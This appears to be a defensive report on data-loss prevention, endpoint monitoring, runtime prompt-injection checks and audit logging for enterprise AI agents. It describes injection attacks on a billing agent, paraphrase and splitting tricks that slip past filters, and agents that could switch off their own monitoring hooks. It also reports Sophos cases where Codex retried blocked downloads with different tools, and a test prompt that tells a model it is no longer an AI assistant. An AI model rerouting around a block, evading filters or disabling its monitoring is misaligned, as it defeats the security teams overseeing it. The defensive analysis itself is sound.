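Administrators can put agents in a security group and apply the policies to that group, so they don't have to edit each policy when they add an agent. Somebody still has to add every agent to the group. Purview has a separate page of agents active in the past 30 days, which a company could compare regularly with the group's members. With agents appearing as fast as the registry figures suggest, it would be sensible to add each agent to the group as part of creating it.

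Encryption, by contrast, can block access the company meant to give. A label that grants rights to "all users and groups" in the organisation doesn't include Agent 365 instances. An agent without its own VIEW and EXTRACT rights can't open the file, and no one is notified. The block protects the data, but it may tempt an administrator under pressure to grant the rights more widely than the task needs.

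### Agents that need a separate policy or integration

Copilot Studio belongs to Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications with little code. Power Platform has its own data policies. *Control 1.5*, an independent guide for financial companies last checked against the products in April 2026, warns that these policies and Purview's use different administration portals and commands. Changing one set of policies does not affect the other.

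Power Platform policies mostly control connections rather than content. An administrator sorts connectors, the components through which an agent reaches a service, into three classes: Business, Non-Business and Blocked. An agent can't combine Business and Non-Business connectors, so a policy can let it read the customer database but not pass the records to a social network. The policies also control where a company may publish an agent. They apply to Copilot Studio agents automatically, and *Control 1.5* says companies can't exempt an agent from them. In this respect they are safer than Purview's policies, because a new agent is covered from the start wherever the company has a policy.

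Developers who build agents outside Microsoft's own AI platforms can use the Purview SDK to apply a company's DLP policies. The agent program sends a prompt or response to Purview, which compares it with those policies, and the program then allows or blocks the text. The SDK became generally available for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, on 1 July 2026, according to Mhungu (2026) in *Data Security & AI Report*. Microsoft also offers direct access to the underlying interfaces and an integration for its Agent Framework.

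The check works only if the agent program makes the call and acts on the result. The billing agent's developers can arrange this, but a customer of ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise can't, because the vendor controls the program. Microsoft describes checks on prompts and responses. The billing agent's developers would also want to check the database rows the agent reads and the replies it posts through the ticket tool, and they should test whether their integration covers both.

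Skyhigh Security, a competitor of Microsoft in this market, offers DLP for Microsoft 365 Copilot through an interface that Microsoft provides. Its *DLP for Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes rules for both prompts and responses, whereas Purview's Copilot rules look for sensitive data types only in what the user types. Skyhigh handles Copilot's file uploads, changes and deletions through OneDrive or SharePoint, which the customer must connect separately. As with Purview, an administrator can therefore set up one part and believe it covers the whole assistant. Skyhigh describes its actions on a match as remediation, which in products connected this way often means dealing with a message after someone has sent it.

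### The Copilot failure of early 2026

Even a correctly configured policy can stop working. In January 2026 customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their DLP policies were set to block this. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service advisory CW1226324, in which Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

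Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros. The Stack (*28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*) could not establish whether the fault began then or earlier. Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February and began to deploy a fix within three hours, according to alerts seen by The Stack. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers.

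Microsoft confirmed the failure in a statement to ITPro, reported in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. It said that the emails were the user's own, that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its data protection policies "remained intact". The first two points limit the harm, because Copilot worked with the permissions of the person asking. The third is true only of the policies' settings. The policies were meant to keep Copilot from processing these emails, and they failed to do so in two common folders for at least two weeks.

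Microsoft hasn't said how many customers were affected, but the case shows that a customer can't assume a policy works just because the portal displays it as active. After the fix, a writer for Office365ITPros labelled a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as confidential, sent it, and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot found the email and declined to reveal its content. A company can run this test regularly with a planted message in each folder. The writer points out that Microsoft could easily have run it too, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items.

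### Why content matching fails with agents

The Copilot fault was a bug, and Microsoft fixed it. Content matching has a more basic problem with agents, because language models are very good at rewording information, and the reworded text may no longer match.

Suppose the billing agent summarises Ana Okafor's record in a reply to somebody else's ticket: "The customer whose card ends in 1111 is having cancer treatment and will pay in March." A checksum test won't work without the full card number, and exact matching has no customer number or surname to find. Fingerprinting doesn't help because the wording is new. A classifier has the best chance because it might recognise a medical statement, but one trained only on English could miss a French translation. A classifier sensitive enough to catch every such sentence would also block many harmless ones.

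Labels don't carry over to summaries either. Microsoft's *Decide where policies need agent-specific configuration* states that when an Agent 365 instance summarises a "Highly Confidential" document, the summary has no label. Borges's statement that agents "inherit and honor" labels can only refer to how agents treat the source files. A company can set a rule to label the new file automatically, but the rule has to recognise the content, which is the original difficulty.

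An agent can also expose sensitive information by combining facts that are harmless on their own. For example, a file listing customers who postponed a payment and another listing the dates of hospital bills could together reveal who is ill. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* says that Copilot can draw on several sources in one answer, and that DLP for separate channels such as email doesn't cover the resulting exposure.

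Finally, an agent can spread a disclosure over several permitted steps. For example, it may read a customer record for its job and write a summary to a shared folder, which another agent later uses to answer a ticket. A DLP system that checks each step separately may flag none of them. An attacker who knows about a length limit can also split data to stay below it. Purview's paste check begins at 30 characters, so a card number sent as four separate groups of four digits never reaches the threshold.

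In Xia and Park's test, the placeholder filter sometimes missed secrets, even though secrets are fixed strings. A filter for customer data would probably miss more, because customer data can be paraphrased.

Content matching is still useful for catching accidental leaks. Employees and agents often copy card numbers by mistake, and an ordinary pattern easily catches an unaltered number. But content matching is a poor defence against a misled agent, because an attacker who can inject instructions can also ask for the data in a form that the filter doesn't recognise.

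### Controls that do not depend on recognising content

An agent can't disclose data it never received, even in paraphrase. For most failed charges, the billing agent needs the amount, date, error code and perhaps the last four digits of the card. The company could give it a database view with only those columns, so it couldn't read the note about Ana Okafor's treatment.

The General Analysis attack on Supabase supports limiting what an agent's account can read. If the account had been able to read only the relevant rows, the same injected instructions would have exposed much less data.

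Microsoft's products offer some restrictions of this kind. Agent 365 instances can open only files that someone has explicitly shared with them. For Copilot, which uses its user's permissions, Office365ITPros recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from it. In October 2026 Microsoft also announced permissions that cover one task for a limited time, so that an agent doesn't inherit all of its user's permissions. JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) reports that the system can reduce these permissions as the task changes. The idea is promising, but the announcement included no results from real use. Someone must also decide which permissions each task needs, which is difficult when the agent chooses its own steps.

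A company can also list the destinations an agent may contact. In Power Platform, an administrator can restrict a connector to certain web addresses, so an agent could call only the company's own services. *Control 1.5* recommends this for agents that handle regulated data, together with a block on the connector that makes unauthenticated web calls. The address filter was still in preview in April and had known limitations. Similar restrictions worked in Pluto Security's tests of Anthropic's Managed Agents.

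A list of approved destinations stops an agent from sending a customer table to an unknown server, whatever form the data takes. It doesn't help when the attacker can read an approved destination. For example, the billing agent must be able to reply to tickets, and the General Analysis attack used that route. Large services such as Gmail and GitHub present the same problem, because an agent allowed to use them can usually reach an attacker's account as well as the company's.

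Data-flow tracking deals with this case by recording where data came from and who may see it. For the billing agent, it could work as follows:

1. The agent reads a ticket from customer A. Software outside the model marks the text as coming from an outsider, and as readable by customer A and the billing staff.
2. Injected instructions in the ticket lead the agent to query customer B's payments. The software marks the result as readable by customer B and the billing staff.
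3. The model has now read both texts, so anything it writes could contain either. The software marks its output as readable only by those who may see both, which leaves the billing staff.
4. The agent tries to post a reply to customer A's ticket. Customer A may not read the output, so the software refuses the tool call.

The software never examines the wording, so paraphrase and translation do not affect it. It can also apply the rule David C cites, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, once the agent has read an outsider's ticket, the software could require a person to approve any change to the database.

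The drawback is that the restrictions accumulate. After step 3, the agent can't tell customer A anything, not even that the charge has gone through. The software also has to monitor every tool call and track who may read each source, which is hard when an agent runs shell commands that mix files. Mhungu reports that Microsoft Research has worked on a system that labels and checks every tool call, but in July 2026 it was still experimental, with no product or preview.

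A company can get part of the benefit with tools it already has, by starting a new session for each ticket and giving that session a temporary database account that can read only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket. The agent could then answer customer A without customer B's payments ever entering the conversation. The software that starts the session would have to take the customer's identity from the ticket system's login, because an attacker can write any name in the text of a ticket.

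## What endpoint tools see and stop

Even an agent that can read only one customer's records can do harm on the computer where it runs. It can install a program, delete files or read the browser's stored logins. Companies already watch for this behaviour with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software.

### What the process record contains

When a program starts, the EDR sensor records its name, its command line, the account it runs under and the process that started it, called its parent. The sensor can also record which files the program opens and which network addresses it contacts. An analyst can follow these parent links to trace a suspicious command back to the application that launched it.

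Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, describe how coding agents appear in such records. They work for Sysdig, a monitoring software vendor, and observed Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI through system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system. All three followed the usual agent loop, starting a short-lived shell to run each command and contacting the model provider again after the shell exited.

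One session went through this cycle five times in ten seconds. The developer saw one response, but the operating system recorded 64 program starts because commands often start other programs.

Establishing that an agent caused these events takes some work. Codex has its own executable, but Gemini CLI runs as a script inside Node.js, which many unrelated applications also use. Hernández and Lo Prete had to identify each agent's installation paths and parent processes separately before they could write reliable rules.

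Some tool calls leave much less evidence on the endpoint than a shell command does. If the billing agent queries the production database through an MCP server on another machine, the agent's computer starts no new process, and its EDR sensor records only a connection to that server.

The process record also lacks the user's request, the text the agent read and the reason for the command. Suppose the record shows that Claude Code started a shell, which opened a file of passwords. The record would be the same whether the developer had asked for help with a faulty configuration or the agent had followed instructions on a web page to steal the passwords. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that prompt injection happens inside the model's computation, which system-call monitoring can't observe, so they look for its consequences.

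Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules for four kinds of event: an agent being installed, an agent reading sensitive files, an unrelated program reading an agent's settings folder, and an agent starting with its safety controls turned off. These events deserve attention whatever caused them. But the approach depends on the attack producing an unusual event. If a malicious ticket leads the billing agent to post another customer's payments in a reply, the agent contacts the same ticket system it uses every night, which isn't unusual. They also give no figures for how often their rules catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

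### A week of alerts at Sophos

The best available data on how existing EDR rules affect AI agents comes from Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026. Sophos, which sells EDR software, examined seven days of June data from its customers' Windows computers and picked out the rule hits caused by AI agents. It counted machines rather than events, so a laptop where an agent triggered the same rule fifty times counted only once for that rule.

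Some of Sophos's rules block an action. Others are silent, which means that they record an action worth tracking and let it continue. The two sets gave very different pictures:

| Type of behaviour | Share of blocking-rule hits | Share of silent-rule hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution of suspicious code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion of security software | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
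| Command and control (contact with an attacker's server) | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

The labels describe the attacks the rules target, so the agents were not necessarily evading anything. Sophos explains that agents make network calls, start child processes and write command lines in some of the same ways attackers do.

In the most common credential-access case, a process decrypts login data saved by the browser. In one example, Claude Code automated a browser using a skill from GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, and the skill had Windows decrypt the user's saved browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the rule was right to fire, because a thief trying to take over the employee's logins would do the same thing.

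In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website using a Windows certificate-management utility that can also fetch files, and that attackers often use to do so. Sophos blocked the attempt. Codex tried again with a slightly different command, tried several more variations ten minutes later, and then switched to a Windows file-transfer utility, which another rule blocked. Sophos notes that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script.

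The Codex case also shows that an agent may treat a block as a technical fault to work around. If a rule blocks only one of several equivalent tools, the agent will often switch to another.

Other hits were less clearly harmless. Claude Code, whose user had turned off permission prompts, closed a browser, ran a script that read the browser's saved credentials, and listed the entries in Windows' credential store. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to write a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not establish why.

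These figures cover one vendor's customers for one week, and Sophos calls the study "first-pass". Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents without triggering a rule, so readers can't calculate how often an agent causes an alert, or whether Codex causes alerts more often than Claude Code.

The sample may also have been very small. The four rules in the credential-access group have shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which exactly match 20, 17, 6 and 4 machines out of 47. The three largest shares among all blocking hits also fit 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger numbers could produce the same percentages, but that would be something of a coincidence. The study is good evidence that ordinary agent work triggers these rules, but its support for the exact proportions is weak.

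### Has EDR reached its limit?

Companies that sell newer kinds of protection tend to say existing tools can't cope with agents. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that agents create risks that "existing defenses were not built to address". In Microsoft's announcement of its agent protection, *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) writes that most security teams can't see agents' activity at all. Sophos, which has an established product to defend, says its rules are "working exactly as designed".

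Shteinberg's claim is too strong if taken literally. Sophos could see which agent started a command, which skill the agent used and what the command did. Hernández and Lo Prete themselves write that many existing rules, such as those for data theft, apply to agents unchanged. But Shteinberg is right about context, because standard records show agents as ordinary processes.

But Sophos's defence also leaves out that a rule can work as designed and still give analysts weaker evidence of an intrusion than it used to. A rule against decrypting browser logins was valuable partly because hardly any legitimate program did this, so an alert usually meant an intruder. Sophos acknowledges that rules which once fired almost exclusively on malicious activity now fire on harmless agents too. This matters because defenders rely heavily on behaviour to detect attacks. The Hacker News cites a CrowdStrike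 report in which 82% of the attacks detected in 2025 involved no malware.

Sophos says the change is still small, and it expects to adjust some rules and keep others. It has already adjusted one that it wrote more than five years ago to catch odd formatting that attackers used to disguise commands. Agents now produce similar formatting by themselves.

The Hacker News suggests limiting exceptions to noise such as repeated downloads, keeping the rules on credentials in force, and basing exceptions on the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the download site. An exception based on the process alone seems risky, because the process is the same whether or not the agent has been misled. If Sophos exempted everything Codex downloads, the exemption would also cover downloads triggered by an attacker who could inject text into Codex's prompt. An exception for Python's official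 website would have solved the problem in Sophos's example and given an attacker very little help.

EDR remains useful for recording what an agent did and for stopping actions that are dangerous no matter who performs them. It has become worse at showing whether anyone hostile is behind an action. Sophos's study doesn't cover misled agents that triggered no rule, which may be the harder problem.

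### How Defender inspects the agent loop

Endpoint tools can get the missing context from the agent program through hooks, if the program offers any. Microsoft began using hooks in June 2026, in a preview feature of its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint.

Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that consults a project's online documentation. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to read a file of secrets and send its contents to an outside address. With runtime protection, as Microsoft calls the feature, the sequence is as follows:

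1. The user submits a question. The agent program passes it to Defender, which scans it for prompt injection before the agent continues.
2. The model asks to fetch the documentation. Defender scans the planned tool call before the program carries it out.
3. The page arrives. Defender scans the text and finds the hidden instructions.
4. In block mode, Defender stops the agent from acting on them, notifies the user and sends an alert to the security team. In audit mode, it sends the alert and lets the agent continue.

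If Defender missed the hidden text, it would have another chance to catch the attack when the model requested the file of secrets. Pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* explains that without hooks, Defender can still see later activity on the computer, but with less context and often too late to prevent it.

| Event | Ordinary process record | What a hook adds |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes a request | A connection to the model provider | The request |
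| The agent reads a web page | A connection to the website | The text of the page |
| The model plans a command | Nothing | The command, before it runs |
| The command runs | The process, its parent, its files and its connections | The output |

Hooks do not show why the model issued a command, but an analyst who has the request and the page can usually make a good guess.

The scan has to recognise an injection from its text, and Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the share of attacks Defender catches or its rate of false alarms. That is a serious gap, because Kim and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a detector often get past it. In its setup guide, Microsoft tells customers to begin in audit mode on a few computers, review the alerts for one to two weeks and report any false positives. A company can use this trial to learn how often Defender would interrupt legitimate work,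 but it won't learn how many attacks Defender misses unless it also plants some test attacks.

Microsoft supplies a test prompt for the feature that tells the model it is no longer an AI assistant and ends with a long identifier. If the prompt is blocked, the hook is connected and Defender is responding. A block is only weak evidence that Defender can detect other attacks, since it may recognise the test prompt itself. The test can still be worth running, because a reader of Appel's setup guide reported that the prompt produced no alert even though every setting appeared to be on.

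Some text may also bypass Defender's scan. Microsoft lists only the prompt, the planned call and the response after completion as inspection points, so a company should test whether Defender catches instructions hidden in an error message or in a file mentioned with an @ sign. Claude Code's hook for filtering tool output can miss both.

### Which agents Defender covers

In June, runtime protection worked with two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, both of which run in a terminal. Appel's guide, which describes a later version, lists six:

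- Claude Code
- GitHub Copilot CLI
- the GitHub Copilot app
- Claude Desktop, in its Code mode
- the GitHub Copilot extension for the code editor VS Code
- the Claude Code extension for VS Code

Microsoft has also added network inspection for agents that Defender can't reach through hooks. Defender checks the traffic between the agent and the model provider for injected instructions. Tool results travel over this connection, so Defender may be able to catch instructions hidden in them before the model reads them. Appel lists OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop as supported. Network inspection doesn't work with agents that accept only a particular security certificate or that use HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's protocol.

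Shteinberg announced in June that support for OpenClaw and Codex was coming soon. Network inspection now covers OpenClaw, but Codex is on neither of Appel's lists. On 17 November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a further extension of runtime protection for local agents on Windows, so the coverage may have grown again.

Administration has become easier too. In June, a company had to distribute the setting with a script. Microsoft's device management service, Intune, now has a ready-made profile for the hook-based checks, though network inspection still needs a script. Appel's guide still describes the feature as a preview that requires test versions of Defender's software, and advises against a broad rollout.

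Coverage depends first on whether the agent's maker offers hooks. If it doesn't, a security vendor has to rely on network traffic or process records. If it does, the vendor must still build support for each agent and update it when the hooks change. AGAT Software supplies hook files for Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw, so a lack of hooks can't be the only reason Codex is missing from Defender's list.

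### Why the settings must be locked

A developer who loses an afternoon to false alarms has a reason to turn the inspection off. An agent may also turn it off if it follows injected instructions to do so, or if the inspection keeps it from finishing a task.

If an agent can edit the file that activates a hook, it could remove the inspection with a single command before taking the harmful action. Often this would not be difficult. Hernández and Lo Prete found that all three agents they examined keep their settings in a folder in the user's home directory, which any program running under that user's account can open. AGAT Software's installer copies its hook files into each agent's profile and lets the user choose which agents to cover.

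Hernández and Lo Prete make the same objection to agents' built-in sandboxes and permission prompts. The agent's own code enforces these controls with the agent's privileges, and a manipulated agent may disable them as part of an attack. Many agents can also start with the controls off, as Claude Code did in one of Sophos's examples. The Hacker News recommends that administrators use centrally managed settings to forbid starting agents this way.

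Tamper protection in Microsoft Defender prevents unauthorised changes to its runtime setting. The hook also has to stay active in the agent program, so a company should try removing it on a test computer and check whether anyone receives a warning. Without a warning, an uninspected agent would look the same in the alert list as one that had never been attacked.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

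None of this helps with an agent the company doesn't know about, such as the unmanaged copies of OpenClaw and Claude Code on employees' devices that Microsoft (2026) described in May.

Defender now searches managed computers for known agents. In June it recognised more than 20 types, including terminal agents, desktop assistants, code editors with built-in agents, and programs that run models locally. Where possible, Microsoft also lists the MCP servers that each agent is set up to use. The discovery feature has since left preview. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade publication Dark Reading, put the number of types at 60 in November, with 65 planned.

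For each agent, Defender shows the user, the device and risky settings, such as automatic approval of every action. It also maps what the agent could reach. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT Desktop has no cloud permissions of its own, but it runs on the computer of someone with an Amazon cloud account. It could use that account to reach stored files, servers and an encryption key. A security team can use the map to decide which of several hundred agents to examine first.

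Administrators can also restrict the agents they find. According to WWT, a Microsoft partner, the first controls used Intune policies to block "common ways" of running OpenClaw. That wording suggests that a determined employee could still run it in a less common way. By November, administrators could restrict other unapproved agents.

A list of 60 known agents won't include a script an employee wrote last week to call a model in a loop. Hernández and Lo Prete's installation rule, which watches package managers and download tools, has a similar limit because it looks for the signatures of particular agents. An inventory also covers only computers that report to it. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) post on endpoint security notes that a device may be missing from the inventory, a sensor may have stopped communicating, or the detection engine may be out of date. A company that finds no unapproved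 agents should check for these problems before trusting the result.

### Containment by the operating system

Process rules and injection scans will sometimes fail to recognise something harmful. Containment limits what the agent can reach, whether or not they detect a threat. Microsoft (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers for this purpose at its developer conference in June.

An agent's developer declares what the agent needs to access, such as one project folder and two web addresses. SC Media reports that the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits while the agent runs. If injected text tells the agent to read the browser's stored logins, Windows blocks the attempt even if nobody has recognised the injection. This also answers Hernández and Lo Prete's objection to built-in sandboxes, because the agent's own code no longer enforces the limits.

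Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes running an agent in the user's session and its tool calls in containers. Windows can filter access to local files, the network and managed services, and a person can still confirm sensitive actions. Windows can also tag the processes an agent starts, which would spare security vendors much of the work Hernández and Lo Prete had to do to tell an agent's processes from other programs.

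A container blocks only what its policy doesn't allow. A developer who isn't sure what an agent will need has a good reason to declare the whole home directory, which lets the agent reach the browser's stored logins. A container also doesn't stop misuse of access the agent legitimately needs, such as the billing agent's access to the database and the ticket system.

Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* describes a joint project with OpenClaw in which Microsoft helped build a Windows application to test the containers with a highly autonomous agent. The test is demanding, but Microsoft and OpenClaw ran it themselves, and the article reports no results from attacks. The containers were in preview in June. In October, the Windows blog post *Microsoft Execution Containers* presented them as policy-driven containment for Windows 11.

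A company can also move the agent off the employee's computer. Windows 365 for Agents, which Help Net Security listed as an early preview in June, runs agents on isolated cloud PCs under the company's policies. A misled agent on a cloud PC can't open the files on the employee's laptop, but it can still use any credentials the company gives it.

### Joining agent records to process records

Hook records contain the request and the planned action, and process records contain what the computer did. An investigator needs both, ideally linked. If an EDR alert shows that a coding agent opened a password file, an investigator with linked records could trace the access back to the shell, then to the tool call, and then to the request or web page that came before it.

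In October 2026, SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, released a product for this called Singularity Agentic Detection and Response. The product puts agent events and ordinary EDR events into one graph, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*. The graph shows the user's request, the AI assistant, the MCP server that supplied the tool, and the resulting file or process. SentinelOne says analysts can also stop one agent mid-action while the rest of the workflow continues.

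SentinelOne's product also flags "intent drift", a gap between what someone asked an agent to do and what it did. This could catch cases that process rules miss, such as an agent that is asked about one customer and looks up another. But the software has to interpret both the request and the action, and requests are often vague. "Fix the failed charge", for example, may or may not cover a change to the billing code. The company's announcement contains no measurements of how well the product detects intent drift.

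Microsoft's version is less direct. Analysts can search Defender's agent inventory, MCP connections and settings alongside its records of processes, files and identities, then write a rule that raises an alert when, for example, an agent with automatic approval appears on an administrator's computer.

A joined record may lack the request if the agent offers no hooks, or the process if a tool runs on another machine. It may also contain incorrect links. When an agent starts dozens of short-lived processes in ten seconds, matching them to tool calls by time alone could easily attach a command to the wrong request.

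### Agents in a vendor's cloud

When an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the customer cannot use EDR sensors, local hooks or Windows containers on the computer that runs it. If the agent connects to one of the customer's own servers, EDR on that server can record the connection and what follows from it, but not the steps that led up to it.

Security products reach these agents through connections to the vendor's platform. SentinelOne says its new product covers Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ChatGPT workspace agents and Claude Managed Agents. Since November, a Defender preview has assessed the settings of agents on Amazon, Google and Anthropic platforms that the customer has connected to Agent 365. The assessment can show that an agent has too much access, but it doesn't record the agent's processes.

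Defender can also check some cloud agents' tool calls as they happen, using a separate system from the one for local agents. Trent warns that these checks don't cover agents outside Microsoft's Work IQ MCP integration or agents with unsupported tools. On some connected platforms, Microsoft can show what someone asked the agent, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. The customer gets this information only if the platform supplies it, and has no process record of its own to check it against.

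## How agent activity becomes a usable security record

Each system around the billing agent keeps its own records. Entra logs the token it issued, Vault logs the database account it created, the EDR sensor logs processes, and the database can log queries. If the agent posts one customer's payments in another customer's ticket, an investigator has to combine these records to work out how it happened. Companies collect them in a SIEM for this purpose, but a SIEM can only join records that share a value, and it can't recover what no system recorded.

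### What an investigator needs

The table lists the fields an investigator needs to reconstruct one action. The right-hand column shows what Claude Code exports when a company turns on export and keeps the other settings at their defaults, according to Anthropic's documentation in late November 2026.

| Field | What it tells an investigator | Claude Code's default |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the action happened | Yes |
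| Agent identity | Which agent acted | The developer's identity, not a separate one |
| User | Whom the agent acted for | Email address and account, if the developer signed in with a Claude account |
| Session | Which other actions belong to the same task | Identifiers for the session and the prompt |
| Model and version | Which model chose the action | In the records of model requests |
| Tool | What the agent used | The tool's name, or just `mcp_tool` for MCP servers the user set up |
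| Arguments, or a hash of them | What exactly the agent asked for | Only their size |
| Policy decision | Who or what allowed the action | Yes, but not which rule applied |
| Result | Whether it worked and what came back | Success, duration and size, but not the content |
| Machine | Where to look for process records | No |
| Shared identifier | Which records elsewhere describe the same action | One shared with hooks, and one for other systems if beta tracing is on |

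A record of one step in the billing agent's work could look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T02:14:07.312Z",
  "agent": "billing-agent",
  "user": "none (scheduled job)",
  "session": "run-5521",
  "model": "example-model-2.1",
  "tool": "billing_db.get_payments",
  "arguments": {"customer": "48213"},
  "decision": "allowed by rule billing-read-7",
  "result": "success, 12 rows",
  "machine": "billing-worker-3",
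  "trace_id": "8d3f0c71"
}
```

Suppose another record from session `run-5521` shows the agent reading a ticket from customer 51907 two seconds earlier. Both actions are normal for this agent. Only the session identifier lets an investigator see that the agent read one customer's ticket and then looked up a different customer's payments.

The customer number is personal data, so a company may prefer to store a hash of the arguments. An investigator who suspects that the agent looked up customer 48213 can hash that number and search for the result. An ordinary hash hides very little here, because anyone can hash all 100,000 five-digit numbers and compare. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not exporting a hash of a company's Claude Code settings by default. A keyed hash, like the one Vault uses for database usernames, prevents this attack as long as the key stays secret. But any hash makes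 it harder to notice something unexpected, since the investigator has to guess the value first.

Like the correlation ID in HashiCorp's Vault pattern, the trace ID links records across systems and could be falsified by the calling software. With beta tracing on, Claude Code passes a trace ID to the shell commands it runs and to MCP servers it reaches over HTTP. The company must also set up its own servers to log the ID.

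### Routes into the SIEM

Records reach the SIEM from the agent program, from the provider that hosts the agent, and from the systems the agent uses.

Agent programs such as Claude Code export their own records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that covers events (single occurrences, such as a tool call), metrics (counts and totals) and traces (the linked steps of one request). The program sends these records to a collector, which can filter them before forwarding them to the SIEM. This route gives the most detail about what the agent planned and who approved it, but it can't block anything. *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)*, a setup guide from the security vendor Nightfall, describes it as "monitor-only".

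Providers offer audit interfaces that cover administration and, increasingly, agent sessions. According to Elastic, which makes a SIEM, Anthropic's Compliance API has more than 300 event types, including sign-ins, role changes, new API keys, data exports and new MCP connections, but doesn't show which tools an agent called or which files it touched. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* described wider coverage in November 2026, with the API covering sessions in Claude Code and in Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, and linking each session to a user. Elastic's description is probably older. Enterprise customers can also retrieve Cowork transcripts on request. These help after an incident, but a SIEM can't use them to raise alerts until someone requests them.

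For OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, a company can use Purview's records, and for Microsoft's own agents those of both Purview and Entra.

The remaining records come from gateways, secrets managers, identity systems and databases. They show what reached each system, regardless of what the agent program reported, but they usually lack the user's request and the name of the model.

### Elastic's pipeline for Claude Code and Cowork

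Elastic's security team monitors how the company's own engineers use Claude Code and Cowork. Niemi (2026), in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes the path an event takes:

1. An administrator turns on export. For Claude Code, managed settings on each computer specify what to export and the address of Elastic's gateway. For Cowork, the administrator enters the address in Anthropic's console.
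2. The agent program on the employee's computer sends its events to the gateway, together with a token that authenticates the sender.
3. The gateway, which is Elastic's version of the OpenTelemetry collector, labels each event as coming from Claude Code or Cowork and writes it to Elasticsearch, Elastic's database.
4. Elasticsearch unpacks the tool parameters, which arrive as one long string, into fields that analysts can search. It also stores costs, durations and sizes as numbers, because it can't add up text.

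Customers of Elastic's cloud service can skip the gateway and send events straight to an address that Elastic runs.

Niemi lists five types of event: the user's prompt, each request to the model, each failed request, each decision to allow or refuse a tool call, and each tool result. Elastic's *Claude Cowork*, the documentation for a later beta integration, lists 16, including new plugins and MCP connections. The decision events are especially useful because they show whether an employee approved an action, but they are vaguer about automatic decisions. Claude Code uses the same value, `config`, for company policy, a personal rule, an earlier approval, its own safety classifier and several other causes. A separate field gives the classifier's verdict when the classifier made the decision, but no field identifies the rule or setting behind a refusal.

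Claude Code exports nothing by default, and when export is turned on, it still omits the text of prompts, responses and tool arguments. Niemi's configuration adds the prompts and arguments. Claude Code then exports shell commands in full, but it shortens other arguments over 512 characters and limits the whole set to about 4,000 characters.

Cowork's export defaults have changed. In April 2026, Niemi wrote that Cowork exported full content automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation in November, current versions export only metadata unless the company sets a policy on each device, though some older versions still send content. A company that set up its pipeline in April could lose prompts and commands from its records when employees update the application, without seeing any error. Cowork sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app export only metadata, even with the policy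 set.

The most serious gap concerns prompt injection. Niemi writes that the user's prompt shows why the agent ran a command, which is true when the agent does what its user asked. After an injection, the reason is in a ticket or web page that the agent read, and the tool result event records only the size of that text. Claude Code can export tool output through its beta traces, up to 60 KB per item by default, but not the output of a call that ends in an error.

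Niemi also proposes joining agent events to EDR records by time and host, but Claude Code's events don't include the hostname, and neither does Elastic's sample Cowork event. An administrator can add it as a custom attribute, but has to write it into each machine's settings because Claude Code doesn't look it up.

Part of the April configuration is already out of date. The gateway recognises Claude Code by the service name `claude-code`, but Anthropic now uses `claude-code-desktop` for local coding sessions in its desktop application. The gateway wouldn't label those events, so they wouldn't reach the dedicated store or go through its field conversions. Niemi gives no figures for lost events or for incidents that the records helped to solve, so the account is better evidence that a company can build such a pipeline than that the pipeline catches attacks.

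### Common names for agent records

Elastic had to write field mappings for two products from one vendor. A company using agents from ten vendors would need many more mappings, unless the vendors agreed on common field names.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines field names for recording agent activity, including `gen_ai.agent.id` for the agent, `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the session and `gen_ai.request.model` for the model. Recording system instructions and messages is opt-in. In April 2026 the project marked these conventions as "Development", so the names could still change. It has since moved them to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

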